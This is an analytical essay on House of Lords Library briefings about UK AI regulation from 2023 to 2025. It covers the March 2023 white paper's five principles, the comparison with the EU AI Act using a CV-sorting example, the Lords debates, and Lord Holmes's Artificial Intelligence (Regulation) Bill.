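# House of Lords Library briefings on UK AI regulation, 2023 to 2025

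## The House of Lords Library and the white paper it explained

The House of Lords Library is the research and information service of the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its staff write briefings that prepare members for debates, and from 2023 a number of these dealt with the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The policy they had to explain came from a white paper (a formal set of policy proposals) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in March 2023. The government proposed five principles that existing regulators would apply within their own fields, with no legal duty to follow them. It proposed no AI regulator and, at least initially, no AI law.

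### The Library and its briefings

The House set up the Library in 1826 to hold English law books, and until the mid-twentieth century it mainly supported the Lords in their work as a court. It added a research service after a committee led by the former minister Lord Eccles recommended one in March 1977. Purvis (2017), who headed the service, described it in *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library*. About 45 people worked at the Library, and they had produced over 300 briefings in the previous year. The researchers were generalists, and a head of research had editorial control. Purvis admitted that strict deadlines made the researchers rely increasingly on blogs and university contacts.

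The Library works for members of the Lords and their staff; MPs have a separate service. Anyone can read the briefings online, but the authors may discuss them only with members and members' staff. In its disclaimer, the Library promises "impartial, authoritative, politically balanced information", and UK Parliament's *Briefing papers* page adds that such papers aim to combine facts with "a range of opinions on each subject". An author therefore has to report the government's case fairly and include other people's views. Authors usually do this by attributing claims to the people who made them. In the July 2023 article on AI, the government "argues", and ministers "contend" and at one point "concede". Members must rely on the critics an author quotes to judge whether the government's argument is sound, so the choice of critics matters a good deal. The Library also warns in its disclaimer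 that it does not necessarily update a briefing after publication.

The House of Lords Library times its briefings to business in the chamber. According to its *Research Briefings* page, staff publish on "every major item of business", and the kind of business largely decides the format. A bill briefing has the bill's number in its title and appears before second reading, the first full debate on a bill. Its author explains what the clauses would do and where the bill came from. An In Focus article is a shorter online piece, usually written for a particular debate. When that debate is on a motion or a question, there are no clauses to follow, so the author has to decide what the subject includes. The division between the two formats is not strict, since Parliament's catalogue also has an In Focus category for bills.

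Three briefings follow the government's AI policy from the white paper onwards:

- 18 July 2023: the House of Lords Library (2023) published *Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation* six days before a debate on a motion from Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench (non-party) peer. He asked the House to take note of advanced AI, its risks and the possible ways to regulate it.
- March 2024: a bill briefing on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill, meaning one that a member who is not a minister brings.
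- Late December 2025 or early January 2026: the House of Lords Library prepared an article for a short debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, after a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service.

In May 2022 the Library also covered an earlier round of Lords committee work on AI policy, and in the 2024–25 session it briefed members on a bill about automated decisions by public authorities.

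### The white paper's mechanism

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, published the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023 and took comments until 21 June (UK government, *AI regulation*, 2023). A policy paper of July 2022 had drawn responses from more than 130 organisations and individuals.

The government described AI by two characteristics instead of giving it a legal definition. The first is adaptivity, meaning that a system infers patterns from data, often patterns that people cannot easily see, which makes its results hard to explain. The second is autonomy, meaning that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. A system with both characteristics falls within the framework, whatever technique it uses.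 Regulators should then look at how the system is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

For all such uses the government set out five principles, which build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- Safety, security and robustness. Systems should work reliably and securely for as long as they are in use, and somebody should keep checking for new risks.
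- Appropriate transparency and explainability. The people concerned should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness. AI should not override legal rights, produce unfair discrimination or distort markets.
- Accountability and governance. It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
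- Contestability and redress. Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them or could do so.

Ministers would issue the principles to existing regulators. Each regulator would use the powers it already had to work out what the principles meant in its own field and publish guidance for firms, jointly with other regulators where a use of AI fell within more than one remit. According to a footnote, a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its remit might face a challenge in court.

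At first, the principles would have no statutory force. *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), the UK government's initial guidance to regulators, called them "voluntary" and left their use to each regulator's discretion. In the white paper, the government expected to place regulators under a duty to have due regard to the principles after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action on one of them. The government also kept the option of dropping the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

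Separate regulators can contradict one another, or each can assume that a risk is somebody else's. The government's answer was a set of central support functions, which it would at first carry out itself. The main text of the white paper has seven of them:

- monitoring and evaluating the framework as a whole
- helping regulators to apply the principles consistently
- assessing risks across the economy, with a common risk register
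- supporting innovators, partly through a "sandbox" in which regulators help firms bring new products to market
- educating businesses and the public
- scanning for new developments in AI
- keeping the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries

The House of Lords Library's July 2023 briefing listed six of the white paper's seven central functions because it quoted the shorter list in the executive summary. The missing function, supporting consistent application of the principles, is important because it included officials looking for regulators whose remit, powers or expertise fell short. The Library's summary matches the white paper on the principles, the order of the steps and the possible duty on regulators.

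The briefing also matches the white paper on the refusal to create an AI regulator, though it leaves out the fuller reasons. The UK government argued that a new body covering all sectors would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of regulators who already knew their fields. The government left room for an independent body to take over the central functions later.

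Under the plan, the government would issue the principles with initial guidance within six months, and within twelve it would encourage the main regulators to publish their own guidance. After that it would publish a first evaluation, which would consider whether the framework needed legislation. The initial guidance came out on 6 February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper.

### The case against legislating

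The government's stated reason was that new "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation by AI firms and slow the state's own response when the technology changed. Donelan wrote in her foreword that "by rushing to legislate too early, we would risk placing undue burdens on businesses." The government was particularly worried about small firms, which may not be able to afford both complicated compliance work and a new product. Nearly nine in ten businesses in the UK's AI sector were small or very small. The government also cited Sir Patrick Vallance, who, in his review of digital regulation for the Treasury, had warned against regulating AI too soon. It said that it wanted better evidence before deciding on a law.

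The government's argument was about timing, and it did not claim that AI needed no rules. It reported industry complaints that the patchwork of existing laws, with no rules common to all sectors, was causing uncertainty and putting customers off. Principles that regulators may ignore seem a weak remedy for that. Some businesses and regulators that replied in 2022 wanted more than voluntary measures, and some regulators doubted that they had the legal basis to consider the principles at all. The government accepted that it might "need to intervene further", through the duty to have due regard.

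Waiting to legislate carries little risk only if Parliament can act quickly once the evidence is available. The government said that it could, citing a sovereign parliamentary system that "reliably allows" for targeted measures. Yet in the same document it made even the modest duty on regulators depend on parliamentary time. That condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that Parliament can act quickly, on which the case for delay depends heavily.

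### A CV-sorting tool under the UK rules

Software that sorts job applications is a good test of the scheme. The draft EU AI Act lists it among high-risk uses, and the UK government worked through the example of a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which offers a service that shortlists candidates from their application forms. Such a system may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired. For example, if it learned from the records of earlier recruits, most of them men, it could rank a woman below men with similar careers.

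Two areas of existing law are relevant to her case. The result may breach the Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees. The government's footnote on the characteristics the Act protects listed eight of the nine and left out pregnancy and maternity, an unfortunate omission in a case about hiring. Data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office oversees, also requires the firm to process her personal data fairly and has specific rules for decisions a machine makes alone. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has an interest because the firm provides recruitment services.

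Under the new framework, the government would support and encourage these three regulators to write joint guidance with others in the employment field. The guidance could cover what information the firm should give about its system, what checks to make on its suppliers, how to test for bias and how a rejected candidate might complain. It could also refer the firm to published technical standards on transparency and bias. This would help a company that wants to behave well, but the framework does not oblige the regulators to write the guidance.

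The candidate gains much less. She may never learn that software ranked her, since the government proposed no general duty to disclose the use of AI and only asked in the consultation whether one would improve transparency. The firm may need sensitive data about applicants to test its system for bias, and the white paper leaves regulators to judge this conflict between fairness and privacy. If she finds out and wants to complain, she has only her existing rights, because the framework would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". The government also left open whether the employer, the recruitment firm or the company that built the model should be accountable for the principles, and thought it "too soon to make decisions about liability". The Library's July 2023 summary omits the points about redress and liability, which a rejected candidate would most want to know.

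Several regulators already have some responsibility for hiring, but the government admitted that other uses of AI might have no regulator. Regulators of legal services, for example, oversee only six reserved activities, so an AI system that writes wills could fall outside their oversight. The government was also unsure whether consumer law would adequately protect people who buy products containing AI, or whether the law of civil wrongs would fill the gap. It had found that many regulators lacked expertise in AI, mainly because they could not recruit it. The largest gap concerned general-purpose models, which the white paper calls foundation models. A single model can underlie a CV sorter, a medical device and a search engine, so a defect in it could quickly affect every product built on it. The government wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's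 remit. It raised the possibility of tracking the computing power that developers use to train them, perhaps with compulsory reporting above a certain size, but judged specific regulation "premature".

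## The July 2023 article and its comparison with the EU AI Act

James Tobin's July 2023 article for the House of Lords Library has five sections. The first three define AI, discuss its benefits and risks, and set out recent calls for faster regulation. The fourth covers the UK government's plans, including the white paper, and the fifth covers those of the EU and the United States. The definitions include a set that Tobin asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write. He included it as a demonstration and warned that such systems sometimes invent facts.

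### Where the figures and the risks came from

Tobin relied on a government study, published in the same month as the white paper, for the size of the UK industry. According to the study, the UK had 3,170 AI companies, with about £10.6bn a year in revenue from AI and some 50,000 people in AI jobs. These companies contributed £3.7bn in gross value added (output minus the cost of inputs) and had raised £18.8bn in private investment since 2016. Three in five belonged to the smallest size class, and small firms as a group had negative value added because they were spending heavily on research. The figures support the government's worry about burdens on small firms, but they come from the same department that made that argument.

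The forecasts came largely from consultancies. In work for the government in 2021, PwC estimated that 7% of UK jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years and just under 30% within twenty, with a broadly neutral effect on total employment. Deloitte thought that AI could raise UK labour productivity by 25% by 2035. McKinsey put the potential value of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, at $2.6tn to $4.4tn a year worldwide. All three firms sell advice on adopting new technology, and PwC made its estimate before ChatGPT existed. Tobin also included a more recent analysis, which he noted was published by OpenAI. It suggested that language models would affect well-paid occupations more than PwC had expected. Tobin gave a source for every figure but cited no academic economist who might have tested them.

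Tobin's list of risks is weaker. It comes from an article on the Forbes website by the futurist Bernard Marr, who named fifteen, including biased decisions, lost privacy, an arms race, declining empathy and the end of humanity. As Tobin gives it, the list has only a line or so on each risk, with no estimate of how likely it is and no indication of which existing laws might deal with it, so a peer could not use the list to decide where new law was needed.

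### The pause letter, the BCS and the Blair and Hague report

Tobin was more careful with the calls for regulation, setting opposing views side by side. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers, engineers and backers of AI, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in creating "giant" AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, organised the letter and also published seven recommendations, including outside audits of certain systems, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm.

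Tobin also quoted a critic of the letter, the BCS, which is the UK's professional body for computing. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, doubted that every country and company would obey a pause when the rewards for breaking it were so large. The result would be an "asymmetrical pause" that helped the least scrupulous. This is a good objection to a voluntary moratorium but not to regulation in general, and the BCS did not claim otherwise. It too wanted independent audits, as well as clear labels and a chance for people to give informed consent before an AI product affected them. The two organisations were closer on audits and labelling than their disagreement over the pause suggests. Both asked for more than the white paper's voluntary principles would guarantee.

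The longest of these summaries concerns a June 2023 report by Sir Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and Lord Hague of Richmond, a former Conservative leader. They thought the state was badly organised for a technology that improved so quickly. They proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would test AI systems and supply the expertise for a regulator. Developers who wanted more publicly provided computing power would have to show that they used it responsibly. Companies would have to label synthetic media, and the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce would report directly to the prime minister.

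Blair and Hague said that the UK could construct regulation going "well beyond existing proposals", and they wanted an AI regulator in the medium term, which the white paper had ruled out. This was the closest the article came to outside criticism of the white paper. Tobin gave members the government's case for voluntary principles at length but quoted nobody who had assessed the white paper directly. The consultation had closed four weeks earlier, and he noted that the government had not yet published an analysis of the replies, but he quoted none of the respondents.

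Tobin wrote that the taskforce had £100mn to develop a British model "akin to ChatGPT" for use in the health service and elsewhere, which seems to be wrong. Ministers said in the UK government's announcement of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, that they would spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". They expected the first pilots in public services within six months, and they mentioned ChatGPT only as an example of the technology. They also referred to "sovereign" national capabilities, which a reader might take for a plan to build a national model, but they did not promise one. In the government's later announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Rishi Sunak described the purpose as leadership "in AI safety and development".

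### The EU's draft rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Tobin called its approach horizontal, because one set of rules would cover all sectors, and risk-based, because the rules would depend on the danger that a system posed to people's safety and rights. The House of Lords Library reproduced the Commission's explanation of the four levels in some detail:

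- Unacceptable risk. The EU would ban these systems. The Commission's examples were social scoring by governments and toys whose voice assistants encourage dangerous behaviour.
- High risk. A supplier would have to meet strict obligations before putting the system on the market. This level included certain uses in transport, exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery, recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts.
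- Limited risk. People should know that they are dealing with a machine, as when they use a chatbot.
- Minimal risk. The EU would add no obligations. Spam filters and AI in video games belong here, as do the vast majority of systems in use.

Systems that use people's faces or other bodily features to identify them at a distance would count as high-risk, and the draft in principle banned police from using them in public places. It made narrow exceptions, such as searching for a missing child, and required a judge or another independent body to authorise each use.

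General-purpose models are hard to place in this scheme because its levels depend on a system's purpose, and a model like the one behind ChatGPT can serve almost any purpose. In February 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the draft, proposed treating AI that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Tobin called them the Act's "original proposers", but the Commission proposed it, as he had already said. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that the change would cover many activities that carried no risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute argued instead that other general-purpose systems needed rules as well.

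By May the European Parliament had taken a different approach, giving providers of foundation models duties of their own, whatever the models' eventual use. Providers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, meet design and information requirements, and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. The Parliament also widened the ban on remote biometric identification and added systems meant to influence voters and social media platforms' recommender systems to the high-risk list. Two months earlier, the UK government had judged it too soon for specific action on foundation models.

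### The CV-sorting tool under the EU rules

Because CV-sorting software counted as high-risk, the white paper's fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, would have to assess and reduce the risks before its first sale. Its data would have to be good enough to minimise discriminatory results, which are a problem when a system has learned from the records of mostly male recruits. The system would have to keep logs so that people could trace how it reached its ranking. The firm would also need documentation from which the authorities could judge its compliance, and it would have to provide for human oversight, accuracy and security. After the sale, it would have to keep managing quality and risk.

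A conscientious firm that followed the UK's voluntary guidance might do much the same work as the EU AI Act requires. Under the Act, a careless firm would also have to do that work before it could lawfully sell the product in the EU.

This long list of duties would do less than it appears to for a woman whom the system wrongly ranks low. The draft required clear information for the user, but the user of a CV sorter is the employer. None of the duties that Tobin listed would require anyone to tell her that software had ranked her or to compensate her, and the EU was working on liability in separate legislation. She would benefit mainly because somebody had to check for the bias before she applied.

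### Who judged the two approaches

Tobin fully compared the contents of the regimes. But to evaluate them, he cited first the UK government and then Blair and Hague, who all preferred to depart from the EU's approach.

He quoted the government as objecting in the white paper that the EU had adopted a "relatively fixed definition" of AI whose lack of granularity could hinder innovation. The passage comes from the government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a policy paper published eight months before the white paper. In the white paper's section on definitions, the government rejected "rigid legal definitions" without naming the EU. The more important problem is that the objection is weak. A fixed definition determines which systems the Act covers, but under the draft, their makers' obligations depended on how the systems were used. A spam filter and a CV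 sorter could therefore meet the same definition and face entirely different obligations.

Tobin left out a better argument that the government made in the white paper. The government said it would not assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, and gave the example of AI that looks for superficial scratches on machinery in critical infrastructure. Classifying that as high-risk would waste effort, and any list drawn up in advance will include some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. But the Commission's summary limited the infrastructure category to systems that could endanger life and health. A scratch detector would probably fall outside that category, so the example is a weaker objection to the EU's draft than to a cruder version of the scheme.

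Blair and Hague objected on economic grounds. They cited a warning from an open-source group, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, that a "one-size-fits-all" law would entrench large firms, and they expected heavy regulation to make the EU a less important market. They recommended that the UK diverge from the EU, broadly follow American standards in the near term, and let British companies volunteer to have their models assessed against EU standards so that they could export. Exporters would have less choice than this suggests, because the Act affects UK companies that operate in the EU and those whose systems' output has an effect there, as Szczepański (2024) explained to members of the European Parliament in *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence*. A British firm that sorted CVs for a German employer would have to meet the EU's rules even if the UK diverged, and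 only firms that sold in the UK or elsewhere outside the EU would avoid them.

Tobin included one independent scholar of regulation, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, but only to compare the EU with the United States. Engler described the American approach as specific to each sector and spread across federal agencies, and said that this contributed to uneven policy. The UK was also proposing to rely on sector regulators, so his criticism was clearly relevant to the white paper, but Tobin did not make the connection.

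Three months later, peers heard a proper case for the EU's approach from Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, whose oral evidence is printed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). She answered the complaint that legislators do not understand the technology by saying that they regulate airline safety without knowing how to build planes. She argued that the questions concerned fundamental rights and democracy, on which technology companies had no special expertise, so the decisions belonged in binding law under democratic oversight. Delay would let the leading companies entrench their position while they worked without rules, and a later government would find it harder to dislodge them. She thought that sensible rules would increase trust and therefore the use of AI.

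Bradford and the critics whom Blair and Hague cited both feared that a few large firms would control the market, but they blamed opposite causes. She agreed with the critics that compliance costs fall disproportionately on small companies, as they had under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and she was unsure that the regulatory sandboxes in the draft would solve this. One remedy was to leave more liability with the companies that build the underlying models. She also doubted whether developers could identify all the copyrighted work in their training data. She worried most about enforcement, because national authorities had applied the GDPR inconsistently and the Irish regulator had more work than it could handle.

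Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, who appeared with Bradford, preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, because a general rule on fairness or safety has meaning only when applied to a particular use. The white paper gives the same reason. But MacCarthy added the condition that agencies unable to get at a company's models or data should receive full authority to inspect them, whereas the UK government did not anticipate extending any regulator's remit. The EU seems to have had the stronger case on recruitment, where the use and the likely harm are well known. The argument is closer on general-purpose models, since even Bradford called the Parliament's proposed duty to assess and mitigate risks "very open-ended".

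### From the draft to the law in force

Tobin correctly expected a final text by late 2023 or early 2024. Szczepański records that the EU passed the Act in March 2024, and it came into force that August. The Parliament's main addition survived in substance. The law has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties on hiring software have taken longer to apply. The Act as adopted set August 2026 for most of them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. The 2023 article's four levels are still a fair outline, but its account of foundation models describes one negotiating position.

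### The debate of 24 July 2023

Members made heavy use of the article. Lord Bilimoria went through the risks of AI in the same order as Marr's list, without mentioning Marr or Forbes (Hansard, 2023). Lord St John of Bletso told the House that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved", repeating ChatGPT's words from the sample that Tobin had printed. Lord Bassam of Brighton, speaking for Labour, cited the Library openly.

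In the debate, peers raised criticism that the article had left out. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, called the white paper "toothless exhortation" and said it failed completely where a use of AI had no regulator. He wanted risk-based rules across all sectors, with specific regulation added in fields such as finance, and pointed out that British developers with international ambitions would have to conform to the EU's law anyway. Lord Ravensdale thought the white paper "pretty sensible" but overtaken by events. He asked ministers to consider, as a minimum, giving its five principles statutory force in the near term. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, questioned whether the UK could become the centre of global regulation. He said the GDPR had become a world standard because of the size of the EU's market, an advantage the UK lacked.

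Two Conservatives asked about the EU directly. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who later introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, asked how the UK's approach differed from others, "not least the European Union". Lord Udny-Lister hoped the UK would never adopt the EU's "prescriptive and restrictive approach", and asked what analysis the government had made of the Act's effect on British companies that trade there.

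Viscount Camrose, the minister, answered neither question. He mentioned the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but not the EU or its Act. He said the government was speeding up work on the central functions, the chair of the taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the white paper was a first step. He added that ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed", but gave no date for legislation and did not say whether the principles would become law. Lord Ravensdale, closing the debate, said he hoped to see an AI bill in the King's Speech that autumn.

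## The March 2024 bill briefing and the consultation response

The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee drew attention to the omission, according to Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023). Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November, and the House of Lords Library published its briefing on the bill on 18 March 2024, four days before second reading. By then the government had replied to the white paper consultation, so members could compare the government's policy with the bill.

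### The consultation response

The twelve-week consultation drew 409 written responses, according to Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In its reply of 6 February 2024, the UK government kept the five principles and left existing regulators to apply them. It reported strong support, including from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework placed no new legal duties on these companies, so their support is weak evidence that it was strict enough. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells saw "very little movement" from the white paper and a regulatory structure that was still unfinished. This assessment is fair for most uses of AI, but the government did change its position on the most capable models.

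The government announced more than £100m for AI research and regulation. Nine research hubs would get £80m, and regulators would share £10m for research and practical tools to build their expertise. At second reading Viscount Camrose, still the minister, described the whole sum as a boost "to upskill regulators and help unlock new AI research and innovation", which could lead a listener to think the regulators' share was larger than it was.

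In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), Camrose told peers that a number of regulators had met a request to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and that the government had put their updates on its website on 1 May. Four regulators were also preparing a joint advice service for innovators, which Camrose expected to open in mid-May. The government said only that it would set up a steering committee "in the coming months", and a year after the white paper it had not yet consulted on the register of AI risks.

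The government's position on the duty to have due regard stayed close to the white paper. According to Hansard's *Second Reading*, Camrose said that ministers anticipated "having to introduce a statutory duty on regulators" after an initial period without one. They would keep this under review, partly by reading what the regulators published in April. He did not say how long the initial period would last.

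The change concerned general-purpose models, which the government had judged in March 2023 to be too early to regulate specifically. In February 2024 it argued for "targeted binding requirements" on the small number of organisations that develop "highly capable general-purpose AI". It defined such AI as systems that can do many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The threshold therefore rises as the technology improves, so a model that met it in 2024 might not meet it in 2026.

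The government began its argument by acknowledging that its own scheme had no obvious regulator for such models. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading developers had voluntarily promised to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. Lord Young of Cookham read peers a passage from the response in which the government acknowledged that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. This is a good argument for compulsion, since a company that keeps a burdensome promise can lose ground to competitors that don't.

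Ministers nevertheless declined to legislate yet. They thought that every country would eventually need to, "once understanding of risk has matured", but that rules made earlier might not work against the risks or might soon be out of date. That worry is sensible for detailed technical standards, but less persuasive against a short law making the existing testing promises compulsory. It is also hard to say when understanding has matured, and a government that prefers to wait can always say that it has not. Holmes asked what ministers expected to know in twelve months that they did not already know. Camrose answered that they were consulting experts on possible binding measures and would publish the findings later that year.

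### The Holmes bill, clause by clause

Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, as introduced, has nine clauses and leaves most of the detail to regulations that a minister would write later.

Clause 1 would oblige the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority with eleven functions, which include all seven of the white paper's central functions in some form. Holmes added others, including the accreditation of independent AI auditors and a review of existing law in areas such as product safety. He told peers that the Authority's scope would not be much wider than that of the unit the science department was already setting up. The bill reverses government policy mainly by giving this work a statutory basis. Camrose said that a central function without one was the most proportionate choice "at present", though ministers might later move it out of central government. Lord Thomas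 of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, objected to doing the work through a small body inside a ministry and wanted an independent regulator. The Authority would have been only partly independent, because a minister could dissolve it by regulations if both Houses approved.

Clause 2 repeats the white paper's five principles, and Holmes said that it would put them "on a statutory footing". The drafting is weaker than that, because the AI Authority must have regard to the principles but the Information Commissioner's Office and other existing regulators have no such duty under the bill. The duty that the government anticipated would have gone further in this respect. Holmes also added principles that businesses should test their AI thoroughly and be open about it, that AI should meet the needs of older, disabled and poorer people, and that any burden should be proportionate to its benefits.

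Clause 3, on regulatory sandboxes, is consistent with government policy. The Authority would work with regulators to let firms test new products on real consumers, on a small scale and with a clear objective. Camrose supported the idea and pointed to the four regulators' new service, although that service offered advice rather than a place to run tests.

Clause 4 would require "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to have a designated AI officer, who would ensure that the business used AI safely and without discrimination. Companies would also have to report the officer's name and activities under the Companies Act 2006. Read literally, the clause covers a corner shop that uses a chatbot to answer emails. Holmes said the officer was a role that need not occupy a whole person in a start-up, and he relied on the proportionality principle to protect small firms. But that principle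 applies to the Authority, while a minister would write the regulations on officers. Camrose thought it was too soon to require such officers even for the most capable systems. He also said the duty could become a disproportionate burden for most uses of AI, which is a fair objection to the clause as drafted.

Clause 5 makes the heaviest demands:

- Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent.
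- Suppliers of products or services involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels and a chance to refuse consent.
- Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to let accredited outsiders audit their systems.

Lord Freyberg, who has a background in the visual arts, welcomed the consent rule. He cited a survey of 1,000 artists and their representatives by the artists' copyright society DACS, in which 74% were concerned about developers training models on their work. The bill might have disappointed them, since it lets a minister treat consent as implied unless the owner opts out. Holmes had promised creators that any use of their work would be negotiated and paid for. Camrose said only that the government would soon provide an update on copyright.

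Camrose also rejected compulsory labels, because no technology for labelling and identifying AI had proved feasible at scale. This is a fair objection to requiring every AI-generated image to carry a mark that other people can detect, but not to the clause's requirement for suppliers, who know what they are selling and can tell their customers in a sentence. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, raised the more relevant objection that compulsory health warnings would make it harder to work with industry to build confidence in AI.

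Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement and to consult people about how to do it. Holmes thought this was probably the most important clause, because people would not trust AI if nobody had asked them about it. Camrose did not discuss it. The remaining clauses define AI broadly, allow regulations to create offences and fines, and apply the law to the whole UK.

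Holmes asked where a person could go if AI had wrongly kept them off a recruitment shortlist. His bill contains no new route for complaints and no right to compensation. It requires labels for customers, but a CV-sorting firm's customer is normally the employer, so the bill places no clear duty on anyone to tell an applicant that software had ranked them low. Applicants would benefit indirectly, because the firm and the employer would each need an officer responsible for preventing discrimination, and auditors could examine the system. The Authority would also have to look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities, which might eventually lead to a remedy.

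### How peers used the briefing

Lord Clement-Jones, quoting the Library, said that it "warns us early on" that the bill "would represent a departure from the UK government's current approach". He thought a departure was a step in the right direction, given the "timidity" of the white paper and the consultation response. Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour, repeated the Library's point and rejected the government's argument that legislation would be premature. She supported the bill's principles without committing Labour to its text.

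The Library's statement is accurate, and neutral enough for either supporters or opponents of the bill to quote. It applies best to the statutory Authority, the AI officers and the labels. It applies poorly to the sandboxes and only partly to the Authority's tasks, most of which ministers had already planned. The Bishop of Worcester described the Authority as formalising a structure that the government was already putting in place, which is a more accurate description of clause 1.

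Several Conservatives preferred Holmes's aims to his proposed methods. Baroness Stowell of Beeston could not support an AI authority, and Lord Vaizey did not think it was the right time to create a safety regulator. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but feared that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim. Lord Ranger thought one body could not carry out all the listed functions without vast resources.

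Lord Young wanted the House to keep the gap analysis in clause 1 even if the bill did not survive in full. He had looked in the white paper and the consultation response for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, and had not found one. In education alone he could name a department and three other bodies, but he could not tell which of them was monitoring the use of AI to mark homework or tutor children at home. Camrose promised that officials would review gaps in regulators' powers, which met part of Young's request without a law.

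### Complaints about powers and priorities

Critics outside the debate disagreed about what was wrong with the government's policy. The Commons science committee wanted legislation. According to Clement-Jones, the committee's 2023 interim report recommended the same mix of cross-sector and sector-specific rules he had called for in July that year. The government responded with its general case for waiting to legislate.

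In a statement quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *UK AI regulation all eyes no hands*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, credited the government with strengthening its "initially light-touch approach". It still called the policy "all eyes, no hands", because the government could monitor risks but lacked the powers and resources to prevent them or react effectively afterwards. Baroness Kidron, Twycross and Holmes all used the phrase at second reading. Camrose pointed to the £10m, the central function and the review of regulators' powers. The money partly addressed the lack of resources, but most of the rest was more monitoring. If the review found that a regulator lacked a power, Parliament would probably have to legislate to provide it.

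The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models four days before the consultation response. The committee found that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted more effort on commercial opportunities and on near-term security and social risks, and it warned that large companies might capture the regulators. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI* quotes a statement by Stowell, who chaired the committee, that the UK should not miss opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks".

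In the consultation response, the government quoted Rishi Sunak's argument that leadership in safe AI would itself attract jobs and investment. It could also cite the research hubs and the £1.5bn it had committed to public supercomputers in 2023. These measures addressed the complaint about opportunities better than the one about copyright, on which Stowell saw "a clear case for government action now".

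The two complaints are more compatible than they look. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted powers to act on risks, and Stowell told the House that existing regulators "must be equipped and empowered" to hold technology firms to account. She also wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models. She disagreed with Holmes about creating a new authority, but in her speech she did not endorse voluntary principles as a permanent arrangement.

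The Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, after the change of government. OpenUK's *Large language models and generative AI* lists a House of Lords publication, dated 15 November, on the report. Its date, six days before the debate, suggests it was a Library article.

### From the Lords to the election

No member proposed an amendment to the Holmes bill, so it went straight from committee stage on 24 April 2024 to third reading on 10 May. The Lords passed it and sent it to the Commons. UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills in the 2023-24 session* (2024) explains that the session ended on 24 May and bills that had not become law went no further. Holmes wrote in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election* that the bill had been "teed up" for the Commons. It would still have had a poor chance of passing there without government support.

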